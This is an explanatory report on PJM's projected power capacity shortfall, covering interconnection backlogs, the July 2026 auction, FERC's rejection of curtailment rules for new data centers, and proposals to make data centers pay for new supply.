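That is about 17,650 megawatts in nearly four and a half years, of which about 10,400 was solar. Solar adds much less accredited capacity than that, because PJM's model puts most of the risk of shortages in winter. All the solar in the July 2026 auction, old and new, counted for only 2,116 megawatts.

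Batteries barely register, at 140 megawatts in total. Developers have now proposed 50,100 megawatts of them in the 2026 round alone.

Far more projects have permission to connect than are under construction. PJM has processed more than 300,000 megawatts of projects since 2020, and developers signed agreements for 103,000 of them, according to PJM (2026). In May 2026, Embert counted about 49,700 megawatts with agreements still in progress:

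- Developers were still designing or buying equipment for 26,169 megawatts.
- They had suspended another 7,647 megawatts.
- They were building 15,889 megawatts, about a third of the total. Some of those plants were already partly running.

Many projects drop out before they are finished. Since 2020, developers have ended agreements for about 24,000 megawatts, including 13,500 megawatts of gas, according to PJM's shortfall report. Embert recorded 9,768 megawatts of withdrawals between January and May 2026, including 990 megawatts from projects in the construction phase.

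### What holds approved projects back

Permits are the most common reason developers give PJM for missing a construction deadline. In 2025, developers made about 110 requests to move deadlines, of which Embert attributes 40 to permits and 36 to equipment. PJM approved nearly all the requests.

Local opposition is a large part of the permit problem for wind and solar projects. PJM cites an estimate from Columbia University's Sabin Center that at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects fail while seeking site approval, largely because of restrictive local rules and community resistance.

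Equipment is a bigger obstacle for gas. By 2025, the main makers of large gas turbines had orders booked several years ahead, so a developer with a site, a permit and a grid connection could still face a long wait. Costs have risen too. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reported that in July 2026 an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas put the cost of a new combined-cycle gas plant at about $3,000 per kilowatt. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost about $3 billion.

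A 2025 law ended the main federal tax credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Most solar farms in PJM's 2026 round will probably miss both dates, since their developers won't have connection agreements until late 2027 at the earliest. Losing the credits may be one reason solar's share fell so far, along with its low capacity ratings.

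### Shortcuts through the queue

PJM has created several ways for projects to skip part of the wait. The largest so far is the Reliability Resource Initiative, a one-time round in 2025. Developers submitted 94 applications totaling 26,600 megawatts, according to Enerdata, and PJM chose 51 projects totaling 11,793 megawatts. Utility Dive reported that PJM expected these to provide 9,400 megawatts of accredited capacity. Most of the projects were upgrades to existing plants, but 12 new plants accounted for more than three-quarters of the accredited capacity.

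The winners joined Transition Cycle 2 and should receive agreements by January 2027, instead of 2028 or later, according to the consulting firm ESAI. But the group has apparently shrunk. In February 2026, PJM counted 41 projects totaling 7,897 megawatts, a third less capacity than it had selected.

In June 2026, FERC approved another fast track, for projects of at least 250 megawatts that can open within three years. PJM can consider up to ten projects a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). In October, PJM accepted the first three, which are two batteries and an upgrade to a gas plant. They have a combined maximum output of more than 2,100 megawatts and should open in mid-2029 (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects*).

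Developers can also reuse existing grid connections. PJM (2026) cites two FERC orders that allow this. One lets the owner of a retiring plant transfer its grid rights to a replacement, and the other approves a quicker process for adding equipment where a plant leaves part of its connection unused. A solar farm, for example, could add a battery that supplies power after dark.

This second option has produced little in PJM. *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway* (Howland, 2026) reports that the neighboring grid operators MISO and SPP are studying about 15,000 and 14,000 megawatts of such projects, mostly batteries. Observers told Howland that PJM's rules get in the way of projects that combine two technologies, so PJM could fix this delay itself.

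On 16 November, PJM proposed cutting the study time for all projects from two years to one. It would study new power plants and large loads together, and demand money and proof of readiness earlier. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026).

Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined process would slow both new plants and new customers. PJM's previous overhaul took almost four years from proposal to the first full round of applications, so there is some reason to worry about another transition.

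### What the July 2026 auction attracted

The July 2026 auction brought in 317 megawatts of accredited capacity from new plants and 208 from upgrades. Owners offered 3,447 megawatts more accredited capacity than in the previous auction, but the maximum output behind those offers rose by only 528 megawatts. Most of the difference came from higher ratings. Power Magazine reported that gas capacity rose by 5,639 megawatts, including about 2,800 from higher ratings and 2,000 from coal plants that switched to gas.

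High prices have not attracted more demand reduction either. Customers who agreed to cut their use in an emergency supplied 7,017 megawatts of accredited capacity, and PJM bought everything they offered. Their offers, measured before PJM applied its ratings, fell from 9,321 megawatts for 2024/2025 to 7,714 for 2028/2029, even though the capacity price rose elevenfold. PJM's 2025 rating changes reduced how much of each promised cut these customers could sell, which may explain part of the drop. PJM (2025) attributed a jump in their accredited capacity in the December 2025 auction to a better rating, since the amount customers offered had hardly changed.

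The auction also gave only 23 months' notice, which was too short for a developer to start a large gas plant in response to the price. PJM plans to return to three years' notice in May 2027. That would be long enough for a battery or an upgrade, but might still be too short for a gas plant without a turbine on order.

The auction also sets a price for only one year, while a gas plant may run for decades. At $325 per megawatt-day and a 79 percent rating, a plant earns about $94,000 a year from capacity for each megawatt of maximum output. Each megawatt costs about $3 million to build, by BNP's figure, so the auction guarantees income worth about 3 percent of the construction cost. Without the price collar, it would have guaranteed about 5 percent. Plants also earn money by selling energy, but lenders can't count on a particular energy price in 2035.

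A contract with a data center could cover ten years or more. In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with developers to arrange such contracts. Thomas, who heads the power producers' group P3, argues that developers are ready to build but need those contracts and transmission lines.

### Retirements and orders to stay open

About 54,000 megawatts of power plants closed in PJM between 2011 and 2023, many of them coal plants. New gas plants replaced much of that capacity, and demand hardly grew, so the closures caused little trouble at the time. PJM now says the closures removed surplus capacity that could have met the growth in demand from data centers.

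Some owners have put off retiring plants because of higher prices. In the year after the July 2024 auction, owners canceled plans to retire 17 units with about 1,100 megawatts of grid rights, according to PJM (2025). Coal capacity still fell by 2,941 megawatts between the last two auctions, through closures and conversions to gas.

The federal government has also ordered plants to stay open. On 30 May 2025, the Department of Energy used its emergency powers to stop two units at the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia from closing the next day. The units can produce about 760 megawatts from gas or oil. The department renewed the order in August and November.

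Such orders help in a heat wave or a cold snap, but they are a poor basis for planning because the department issues them for up to 90 days at a time, while PJM buys capacity for a full year, about two years ahead. An old plant also needs repairs that its owner may not want to pay for without knowing how long the plant will run.

### Who is right about the cause?

PJM blames sudden demand growth, power plant retirements and obstacles outside its control. In its shortfall report, it argues that the main constraint has moved from regulatory delays to "physical and economic realities". Developers have long blamed PJM's interconnection queue. In 2024, VC Renewables, a developer owned by the energy trader Vitol, called PJM's explanation of why approved projects went unbuilt "misleading", Utility Dive reported. Generators place more of the blame on price caps and political intervention.

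PJM's interconnection queue is a good explanation for the shortage of new plants up to 2027. A project had to apply by 2021 to open in 2027, so developers responding to demand in 2024 were too late. But PJM has now approved about three times as much capacity as developers are building, so faster studies would not help most of the approved projects.

The queue still matters for gas. Most approved projects are solar farms, wind farms and batteries (Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* counts more than 50,000 megawatts). The 81,100 megawatts of gas projects in the 2026 round would add much more winter capacity, but PJM has only just started studying them.

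Generators reasonably argue that low prices before 2025 discouraged new plants. Developers dropped 13,500 megawatts of gas projects that already had interconnection agreements, so something other than a slow study finally stopped them. The capacity price for most of PJM was $50 per megawatt-day or less in each of the three delivery years before 2025/2026, which would have made those plants hard to finance. PJM did not break down the reasons, and permits or equipment costs may have stopped some of the projects.

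The price collar cannot have caused the current shortage, because it began in 2025, years after developers would have had to apply to have new plants running by now. It could still discourage later plants.

The shortage appeared when demand forecasts rose and few new plants were far enough along to meet the expected demand. Retirements alone do not explain it, because PJM still had a reserve margin of 20.4 percent for 2024/2025, after nearly all of the 54,000 megawatts had closed.

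### The balance through 2028 and beyond

The first four rows of the table use PJM's auction figures. The other rows are rough estimates of what would happen if supply stayed at its 2028/2029 level. They assume that peak demand rises in a straight line to the 222,000 megawatts PJM forecasts for 2036, and that PJM still needs 0.94 megawatts of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand.

| Delivery year | Forecast peak (MW) | Requirement (MW) | Supply (MW) | Surplus or shortage (MW) |
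|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 153,883 | 144,450 | 145,110 | +660 |
| 2026/2027 | 159,329 | 146,105 | 146,244 | +139 |
| 2027/2028 | 164,579 | 152,400 | 145,777 | –6,623 |
| 2028/2029 | 165,954 | 156,013 | 149,182 | –6,831 |
| 2029/2030 (estimate) | 173,000 | 162,600 | 149,200 | –13,400 |
| 2030/2031 (estimate) | 180,000 | 169,200 | 149,200 | –20,000 |
| 2032/2033 (estimate) | 194,000 | 182,400 | 149,200 | –33,200 |
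| 2036/2037 (estimate) | 222,000 | 208,700 | 149,200 | –59,500 |

The last figure is close to the shortage of up to 60,000 megawatts that PJM executives warned of in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026). Some new supply will certainly arrive, so these figures are not predictions. S&P Global (2026) expects planned projects to add about 14,000 megawatts by 2030, about half of the growth in peak demand.

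New gas plants can't close the 2028/2029 gap because the delivery year begins in June 2028, too soon to build them. Closing it with gas would take about 8,650 megawatts of new plants at a 79 percent rating, and cost about $26 billion at BNP's figure. Help will have to come from quicker sources, such as batteries, plant upgrades, delayed retirements and customers who agree to cut their use. PJM's planned backstop procurement could also help. The gap would shrink most easily if demand came in lower. If the utilities' autumn cuts to their forecasts are as large as the Jefferies estimate implies, they would remove most of the gap.

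After 2028, PJM would need about 6,600 megawatts of extra accredited capacity every year to stop the shortage from growing. If their average rating matches the original group's, the remaining projects from the 2025 fast-track round would provide roughly that much in total, enough to cover about one year of growth.

Whether new supply closes the gap therefore depends on how much of the 2026 round developers build. If they complete a third of its gas plants and batteries by the summer of 2032, those projects and the fast-track ones would together add about 36,000 megawatts of accredited capacity, enough to cover the estimated 33,200-megawatt shortage. If they complete only a fifth, PJM would still be about 9,000 megawatts short. Both estimates assume that PJM accredits the gas plants at 79 percent of their capacity and the batteries at 50 percent.

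A completion rate of one third is optimistic, because only about a third of Transition Cycle 1 got through its studies, and developers often abandon projects after that point. The calculation also assumes that no more plants retire and that developers can get turbines in time. ReliabilityFirst, the body that oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's territory, found that PJM would meet its reserve target beyond 2035 if developers built everything in the queue, but it does not expect them to.

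Slower demand growth would make the shortage much smaller. If peak demand grew half as fast after 2028, the shortage to fill by 2032 would be about 20,000 megawatts, and completing a fifth of the gas plants and batteries would be enough to fill it.

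## Would PJM cut power to new data centers in a shortage?

As of early December 2026, PJM has no rule for cutting power to new data centers before other customers. It asked FERC to approve one in August, but FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. In a shortage this winter, PJM would spread the cuts across its territory, and local utilities would decide which customers to disconnect.

Cutting power to new data centers in a shortage appeals to PJM because it is faster than building power plants. If a data center can do without grid power in the few hours when supply is tightest, PJM needs less capacity to serve it.

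### Why PJM thinks its market is stuck

PJM explained its reasoning in a white paper, *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, on 6 May 2026, after its board asked in January whether the market's basic assumptions still held. Two weeks later, PJM's chief economist presented the argument to members in slides with the same title. Graf (2026) started with two ways electricity differs from other goods. Most customers pay a flat rate, so they have no reason to use less when power is scarce. And when supply runs short, everyone shares the cuts, including customers whose suppliers had bought enough in advance. A supplier can therefore buy too little and get much the same reliability.

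The capacity market deals with this by buying capacity for everyone and spreading the cost. Graf credits it with nearly 20 years of reliable supply, during which investors built more than 40,000 megawatts of plants. But the market's designers expected demand to grow slowly and plants to take about three years to build. They also expected investors to rely on auctions that set prices one year at a time when deciding to build. Graf estimates that a plant now takes four years to build at best and six or more at worst, and expects the market to take about a decade to adjust.

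PJM thinks high prices now discourage the investment they should attract. Customers without long-term contracts pay the full price increase, politicians step in to limit it, and investors who expect more intervention don't build, so the shortage continues. Graf calls this a "credibility trap" and blames the lack of long-term contracts, which the market's designers had assumed most customers would have.

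The price collar did not cause the present shortage, so the trap better describes the risk ahead. Still, according to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM itself called its capacity market's current design incompatible with securing enough supply, partly because it guarantees a price for only one year.

### Three ways to change the market

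PJM offered three options, but its chief executive, David Mills, wrote that it had "deliberately refrained from recommending a path", as quoted in E&E News' *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*.

| Option | Who must buy supply | Who goes without in a shortage | PJM's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A: stabilized markets | Utilities and retail suppliers, or PJM for them, several years ahead | Everyone shares the cuts | 2 to 4 years |
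| Path B: differential reliability | New large users bring supply or accept a lower priority | Customers with lower priority | Some parts soon, others many years |
| Path C: energy market transition | Utilities and retail suppliers, through long-term energy contracts | Everyone shares the cuts | About a decade |

Under Path A, suppliers would have to show before each capacity auction that they had already bought most of what their customers need. PJM could also run a multi-year auction for them. The slides don't give a minimum contract length.

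Suppose a supplier needs 100 megawatts of capacity and has bought 90 of them for several years at $200 per megawatt-day (made-up numbers). If the auction price is $330, the supplier pays $21,300 a day instead of the $33,000 it would pay to buy all 100 at auction. If the price drops to $30, it pays $18,300 instead of $3,000. Graf concedes that long-term contracts move some of the risk from investors to customers. Sellers could also take advantage of suppliers who are legally required to buy, so PJM would need rules against that and time to phase the requirement in. Data centers might have to post deposits or letters of credit worth billions of dollars, according to Energy-Storage.news' *The urgency is real*.

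Path C would let energy prices rise much higher in emergencies, as Texas does, so that plants would earn more from energy and less from capacity. Graf argues that lenders prefer long-term energy contracts to capacity contracts because politicians can change the capacity rules with a single decision. He admits that Path C would not help in 2027 or 2028.

He also argues that it would not raise the total cost of reliable power. That holds only if capacity charges fall as energy prices rise and customers have contracts before the next cold spell. Otherwise, customers could pay far more for energy and save little in uplift, as in the monitor's Winter Storm Fern estimate. PJM nevertheless wants to change its reserve market without waiting for a decision on the three paths.

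### What the white paper proposes for new data centers

Path B would ration power openly. States could choose different levels of reliability, or some types of customers could get more protection than others. One example in the white paper, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, is a system that protects households while "unbacked new large load additions", meaning those without new supply to match, "are curtailed first".

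Graf's slides are firmer. They say that large new users who bring no generation "should face interruption before legacy customers", and that work on the order in which customers are cut off is needed in the near term, whichever path the region picks. So although PJM recommended no path, it had taken a position on who should lose power first. It was not proposing to turn new data centers away or to cut off existing ones first.

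The broader versions of Path B would need FERC, state regulators and state legislatures to act together, which Graf expects to take years. It looked easier to make new data centers the first to lose power in a shortage.

### How connect and manage would have worked

PJM had been working on the idea since 2025. Its first plan covered new users of 50 megawatts or more, who would not have had to buy capacity but would have lost power before other large customers. Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15* describes the heavy criticism the plan drew. In January 2026 the board told staff to try again, and PJM's members set up a task force in March. The American Public Power Association described the new version, called "connect and manage," as a temporary measure until new plants catch up with demand.

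The board put the plan forward in late July. PJM filed it with FERC on 13 August under a new name, Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM said data centers accounted for 30,000 of the 32,000 megawatts of growth in forecast demand between 2024 and 2030.

The plan covered new large loads, starting with the 2027/2028 delivery year. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, a data center could bring new capacity, rely on supply from PJM's planned backstop procurement, or accept possible power cuts.

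Bringing capacity meant covering the new users' full peak demand. If PJM counted accredited capacity, as it does in its auctions, a 500-megawatt data center would need about 630 megawatts of gas plants rated at 79 percent, or 1,000 megawatts of batteries rated at 50 percent.

In a shortage, the cuts would have reached a data center in several steps. The details come from a May draft by PJM (2026) and the American Public Power Association's account of the August filing:

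1. PJM works out how large a cut it needs and divides it among areas, in proportion to the new large load in each area that has no new supply behind it.
2. It gives each utility a number of megawatts. It does not contact the data centers.
3. The utility spares data centers that brought capacity and tells the others to cut.
4. The owner of the transmission line opens a circuit breaker within 10 minutes.

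The board's January instruction put these cuts ahead of PJM's "pre-emergency" measures, according to Exelon's *Develop Process to Provide Large Load Customers Flexibility to Connect* (2026). Those measures include calling on customers PJM pays to reduce their use. Households would lose power only if the cuts, the pre-emergency measures and PJM's other emergency steps were not enough.

It is hard to estimate how many hours a year this would involve. PJM used shortage pricing for less than seven hours in the first quarter of 2026, but it still had all the capacity it wanted then. Its reserve will be much thinner from June 2027, so shortages should become more frequent. Some might also come outside extreme weather. A PJM manager told FERC in October that data centers use nearly the same amount of power all year, which makes it harder to schedule maintenance in spring and fall (PJM Inside Lines'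 *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026)).

### A 500-megawatt data center on a cold morning

Suppose PJM is 2,000 megawatts short for six hours on a January morning. New data centers without their own capacity are using 5,000 megawatts, and two of them, at 500 megawatts each, are in the same utility's area. That area has a fifth of the total, so it has to cut 400 megawatts. If the utility splits the cut evenly, each data center has to give up 200. (All the numbers in this example are made up, except where a source is named.)

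If the utility opened a breaker, it could disconnect the whole site or a large part of it, so the data center's operator would want to make the 200-megawatt cut itself first.

**Backup generators** are the quickest way. Large data centers normally have diesel generators that start within about a minute of a power failure. Supplying 200 megawatts for six hours would take about 84,000 gallons of diesel, at a typical 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, and cost about $340,000 at $4 a gallon.

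A far larger switch to backup power happened by accident on 22 July 2026, when nearly 4,000 megawatts of data centers in northern Virginia suddenly left the grid. Grid operators had to act fast to control the resulting jumps in voltage and frequency, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). The backup generators can clearly carry a lot of load, but switching many sites over at once could cause another emergency, so utilities would need to stagger the cuts.

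**Batteries** produce no fumes, but they run down. A 200-megawatt battery that lasts four hours would power the data center through most of the morning but run out two hours too early. In a long cold spell, it would also have to recharge between the morning and evening peaks, when power might still be scarce. At a 50 percent rating, it would provide only 100 megawatts of accredited capacity, far too little to exempt the site from cuts.

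**Shifting computation** could be the cheapest option for some sites. Suppose half the power goes to training AI models or other work that can wait. The operator can save that work's progress and pause it. The idle machines and their cooling still use a fifth of their normal power, so pausing 250 megawatts of work frees the 200 megawatts the utility asked for. Requests from users can't wait six hours, so the operator would have to send them to a data center with spare machines outside PJM. Moving them within PJM, such as from Virginia to Ohio, would not reduce the shortage.

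If PJM were 5,000 megawatts short, the data center would have to give up all 500 megawatts. Pausing work would then cover less than half of the cut, and the generators would have to supply most of the rest.

### Pollution and the operators' willingness

Diesel generators are much dirtier than modern gas plants. A large emergency unit built to the older federal standard can emit around 6 kilograms of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, for each megawatt-hour. If such units replaced the full 2,000 megawatts for six hours, they would emit about 70 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. Units with modern exhaust controls would emit roughly a tenth of that.

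A few hours of diesel exhaust is probably better than a blackout in freezing weather, and PJM might otherwise have to run old oil plants. This argument is weaker in northern Virginia, where many data centers sit close together near people's homes and would all run their generators at once. Air permits also tend to limit how long emergency generators can run when the power hasn't failed. States could require cleaner generators or batteries as a condition of connecting early, which would reduce the pollution but raise the cost.

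Operators would mainly weigh interruptions against delay. Twenty hours of cuts a year is 0.2 percent of the time. Graf estimates that a data center can connect in two to three years, so waiting for a matching power plant could mean losing a year or more of business. By that comparison, most operators should accept the interruptions.

But customers have been slow to volunteer for the emergency cuts that PJM already pays for, even at much higher capacity prices. At $325 per megawatt-day, a promise to cut 500 megawatts would earn up to $59 million a year. A data center under connect and manage would face cuts earlier than those volunteers, without that payment. The offer would be fairer if the data center were exempt from buying capacity, which would save it about $56 million a year at the same price.

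### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of such loads. It rejected the proposed power cuts and the rules on bringing new capacity, either because they appeared to be outside FERC's authority or because PJM had not shown that they were reasonable and free of undue discrimination (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*).

The problem of authority arises because federal law lets FERC regulate transmission and wholesale sales but leaves retail sales to the states. A data center usually buys its power from a local utility, which makes it a retail customer. PJM tried to stay within federal authority. Its June proposal relied on FERC's power over transmission and left the cuts to "critical actions at the state level" (PJM, 2026). For the same reason, it gave each utility a number of megawatts and issued no orders for particular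 data centers. FERC still found that the plan intruded on the states' authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

States could order the cuts themselves, but PJM would need many of them to agree. A state with a lot of data centers has reason not to, because it collects tax revenue from them while its neighbors bear part of any regional shortage. Graf described the same problem among suppliers.

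PJM answers the charge of discrimination by arguing that existing customers paid for the shared system and new data centers would be "borrowing reliability" from it. Seniority is a poor argument by itself. A family that moved to Virginia last year didn't pay for the old power plants either, and a data center that opened just before the cutoff strains the grid as much as one that opened just after. PJM has a better argument in the size and speed of the new demand, because a single data center can add as much as a city, faster than anyone can build a plant to serve it. A new data center could also avoid the cuts by bringing its own capacity.

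That last point only helps if data centers can get the capacity. One opening in 2028 could not get a large new gas plant in time, so it would have to find batteries, plant upgrades or a place in the backstop procurement. Many would have little practical choice. FERC did not rule out every form of priority, and PJM could return with better evidence on this point, but the limit on its authority will be harder to overcome.

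In March, FERC had also denied the monitor's request for a ruling that PJM can refuse service to large loads it can't supply reliably (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026).

A voluntary arrangement has better prospects. According to the National Law Review, FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to offer new kinds of transmission service to customers located at a power plant who are willing to limit how much power they take from the grid, and it later upheld most of that order. Because those customers choose the limits, the arrangement raises fewer questions about discrimination, but it doesn't cover data centers that aren't located at a power plant.

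### How much could flexible data centers help?

If enough new data centers could reliably switch off, PJM would not need to buy capacity for them. About 44 percent of the forecast data center growth would have had to be interruptible to close the gap in the July 2026 auction and begin to lower the price.

Douglas (2026), in *FERC Denies Plan That Would Shield Energy Customers*, told West Virginia listeners that the rejected plan would have protected ordinary customers from competing with data centers for power. The plan would have made those customers less likely to lose power, but any savings on their bills would have come mostly from PJM's related decision to leave unsupplied data centers out of the capacity auction. PJM reversed that decision after FERC's order.

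Connect and manage would have done little to lower the high energy prices of early 2026. PJM designed it for capacity shortages, but expensive gas and full transmission lines drove up prices during Winter Storm Fern. When a line is full, though, a small cut in power use in the right place can save a lot of money. In the earlier two-area example, a 60-megawatt cut by a data center in East would bring the price back down from $2,050 to $300 and save the area about $2.6 million in an hour.

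A data center that paid the hourly price would have a strong reason to make that cut, since its diesel would cost about $280 per megawatt-hour. Graf wants PJM's members to discuss higher emergency energy prices partly to encourage this. Until large users face those prices, or someone pays them to respond, they have little reason to switch off when a line is full but PJM as a whole has power to spare.

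## Can data centers be made to pay for their own supply?

States can make data centers pay for the lines and plants that utilities build for them, and some already do. PJM also plans to buy new supply in March 2027 and charge the cost to the areas where data centers are growing. It is much harder to recover the extra money that other customers pay existing plants when data centers push up the auction price. The monitor estimates that this extra cost was roughly $4.2 billion in the July 2026 auction.

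### How a single price shifts the cost

Suppose customers on a small grid need 1,000 megawatts of capacity, and the owners of its old plants will sell that much for $50 per megawatt-day. A data center then asks for another 100 megawatts, which only a new plant can supply, at $300. (The numbers are made up, and the example leaves out reserves.)

In a capacity auction, every seller receives the same price, so the old plants get $300 too. The table compares the auction with a separate purchase for the data center.

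| Cost per day | Before the data center | One auction for everyone | Separate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | $50,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Data center | None | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The data center pays the full $30,000 cost of the new plant either way, so in that sense it pays for its own supply. But in the shared auction, existing customers pay six times as much as before for the old plants, and the extra $250,000 a day goes to those plants' owners. Consumer advocates call this cost shifting.

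If PJM buys capacity for the data center and the center never opens, existing customers pay both the $300,000 and the $30,000 for the new plant.

A separate purchase protects other customers only if it brings in new supply. If the data center instead contracts with an old plant for 100 megawatts, the other customers are 100 megawatts short. They then need the new plant themselves, and their price rises to $300 anyway.

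### The monitor's queue and its dedicated auction

The monitor first proposed a queue for large loads. PJM would let a data center connect only when the grid had enough capacity to serve it reliably. A data center that brought its own new plant could connect sooner. In the example, the auction price would stay at $50 while the data center waited. If it never opened, nobody would have bought capacity for it.

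No developer would build a plant that needed $300 while the auction paid $50, so the data center would have to offer a contract. In practice, the queue therefore comes close to requiring data centers to bring new supply. The queue also lacks a clear legal basis, because in March FERC denied the monitor's request to confirm that PJM could make large loads wait.

In July, Monitoring Analytics proposed taking data centers out of the regular capacity market and buying capacity for them in a dedicated auction. The data centers would pay the price set in that auction, and their demand would no longer raise the price for other customers.

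The July 2026 results suggest how a dedicated auction for data centers might turn out. The forecast included 21,470 megawatts of data centers, which needed about 20,200 megawatts of accredited capacity. Without them, the rest of PJM would have had a surplus of about 13,400 megawatts. Even if that whole surplus had gone to data centers, a dedicated auction would have been short by 6,831 megawatts, the same as the real one.

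The main design question is who may sell in a separate auction for data centers. If existing plants could choose between that auction and the regular one, their owners would move to the one with the higher price until the prices were about equal, and other customers would lose most of the benefit. If existing plants had to stay in the regular auction, data centers would need 20,200 megawatts of new capacity, but new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts in July.

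A compromise would leave existing data centers in the regular auction and move only the growth in data center demand to a dedicated one. That would still require about 15,500 megawatts. FERC would have to approve the dedicated auction, and PJM would need to show that a separate price for one type of customer was not undue discrimination.

### Bringing new generation

A data center company can also build a power plant itself or pay a developer to build one. The company then bears most of the risk that the data center opens late or not at all, although it could sell the plant's output to someone else.

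Most of the largest data center companies could afford to pay for their own supply. An AI data center, including its chips, can cost tens of billions of dollars per 1,000 megawatts, while a gas plant of that size costs about $3 billion. Getting a turbine and a grid connection in time is harder than paying for the plant.

PJM's plan for data centers that bring new capacity was part of the connect-and-manage filing that FERC mostly rejected in October, so bringing capacity remains voluntary. PJM encourages it by matching large customers with developers.

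A new plant doesn't cover the cost of strengthening the wider grid. In July, consumer advocates from five states said a FERC order on large loads in PJM had failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### What state tariffs require

A tariff is a set of prices and terms that regulators approve for a group of customers. State commissions in Indiana, Ohio and Virginia approved the three tariffs below in 2025. Virginia's takes effect in January 2027.

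| Utility | Customers covered | Contract | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | New users of at least 70 MW at one site | 12 years, after up to 5 years of growth | 80% of contracted demand |
| AEP Ohio | New data centers above 25 MW | Up to 12 years, including 4 years of growth | 85% of contracted demand |
| Dominion (Virginia) | Users of at least 25 MW | 14 years | 85% of contracted demand for power lines, 60% for generation |

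Suppose a data center in Ohio contracts for 100 megawatts but uses only 30, and delivery costs $5,000 a month per megawatt (a made-up price). Under the 85 percent minimum, it pays for 85 megawatts, or $425,000 a month, instead of $150,000. Without the minimum, AEP Ohio would have to recover the $275,000 difference from its other customers or absorb the loss.

These tariffs are the strongest protection now available against a utility building for a customer who doesn't show up, but they cover the utility's own costs, not the PJM auction price. AEP Ohio only delivers power, so its minimum payment doesn't cover capacity.

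Tariffs can lower the auction price indirectly by discouraging speculative requests from data centers. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers shrank from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000 after regulators approved its tariff. When fewer speculative projects enter PJM's forecast, PJM needs to buy less capacity.

### The ratepayer protection pledge

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay for the power and infrastructure whether or not they use them.

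If the companies kept all of these promises, they would prevent much of the cost shifting in PJM. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it, and many of the developers who build data centers and lease them out haven't signed. The pledge may be most useful in negotiations, because a utility or state commission can ask a company that signed to put the same terms into a contract.

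### How the remedies compare

The table also includes PJM's backstop procurement, its planned one-time purchase of new supply.

| Remedy | Who pays for new supply | Who bears the risk if a data center never opens | Who must approve | Does it keep data centers from raising the auction price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for large loads | Mostly the data center, through a contract | The data center and its supplier | FERC, and probably the states | Yes |
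| Dedicated auction | Data centers | Data centers, if they post enough collateral | FERC | Yes, if existing plants can't switch auctions |
| Bringing new generation | The data center | The data center or the plant's developer | Nobody, if voluntary | Yes, if the plant is really new and opens in time |
| State tariff | The data center, up to the contract's terms | The data center, up to the minimum payment | State commission | No |
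| Ratepayer pledge | Companies that signed | Companies that signed, if they keep their promise | Nobody | Only if they add enough supply |
| Backstop procurement | Suppliers in areas with growing large loads, and then their customers | Customers in those areas, unless states protect them | FERC, with state rules on retail rates | Partly, by adding supply to later auctions |

### How the backstop procurement began

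On 16 January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called on PJM to hold an emergency auction in which data center developers would contract for new power supplies. Hours later, PJM's board announced its own backstop plan (Bloomberg, *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability*, 2026).

The two plans differed on who would pay. According to Utility Dive, the board wanted to charge utilities and other suppliers instead of having data center developers sign the contracts. PJM would then have a creditworthy company to bill for each area, but someone else would have to pass the cost on to the data centers.

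PJM originally planned to hold the procurement in March 2027, although the administration and governors had asked for September 2026. In April, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said she was "perplexed" by the later date. In May, PJM moved the procurement up to September 2026, according to Energy Central.

PJM worked out the rules with its members in a fast-track process. PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) describes the rules as they stood at the end of June, after two days of meetings on competing proposals. The board decided in late July, and PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July.

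### What PJM would buy

The plan's main terms were:

- PJM would buy enough capacity to fill the 6,831-megawatt gap left by the July auction.
- Only new supply could take part.
- Contracts could last up to 15 years.
- The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt-day.

PJM would reduce the target if data centers or utilities arranged new supply themselves, so that customers did not pay for the same capacity twice. A data center could also reduce the target by agreeing to cut its demand, according to a PJM fact sheet. Utilities that supply their own capacity outside the regular auction would not take part or pay.

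The long contracts address one reason developers haven't built more plants. At the $555 price, a gas plant with a 79 percent rating would earn about $160,000 a year for each megawatt of maximum output. Over 15 years that comes to $2.4 million, or about 80 percent of the $3 million construction cost, before interest. The July auction guaranteed about 3 percent of that cost.

The $555 limit is close to the price PJM simulated for the July auction without the price collar. Paying $555 instead of $325 for all the capacity PJM bought in July would have cost about $11.6 billion more for one year. Paying it only for the missing 6,831 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Buying the expensive new supply separately would let PJM avoid paying that price to all the existing plants.

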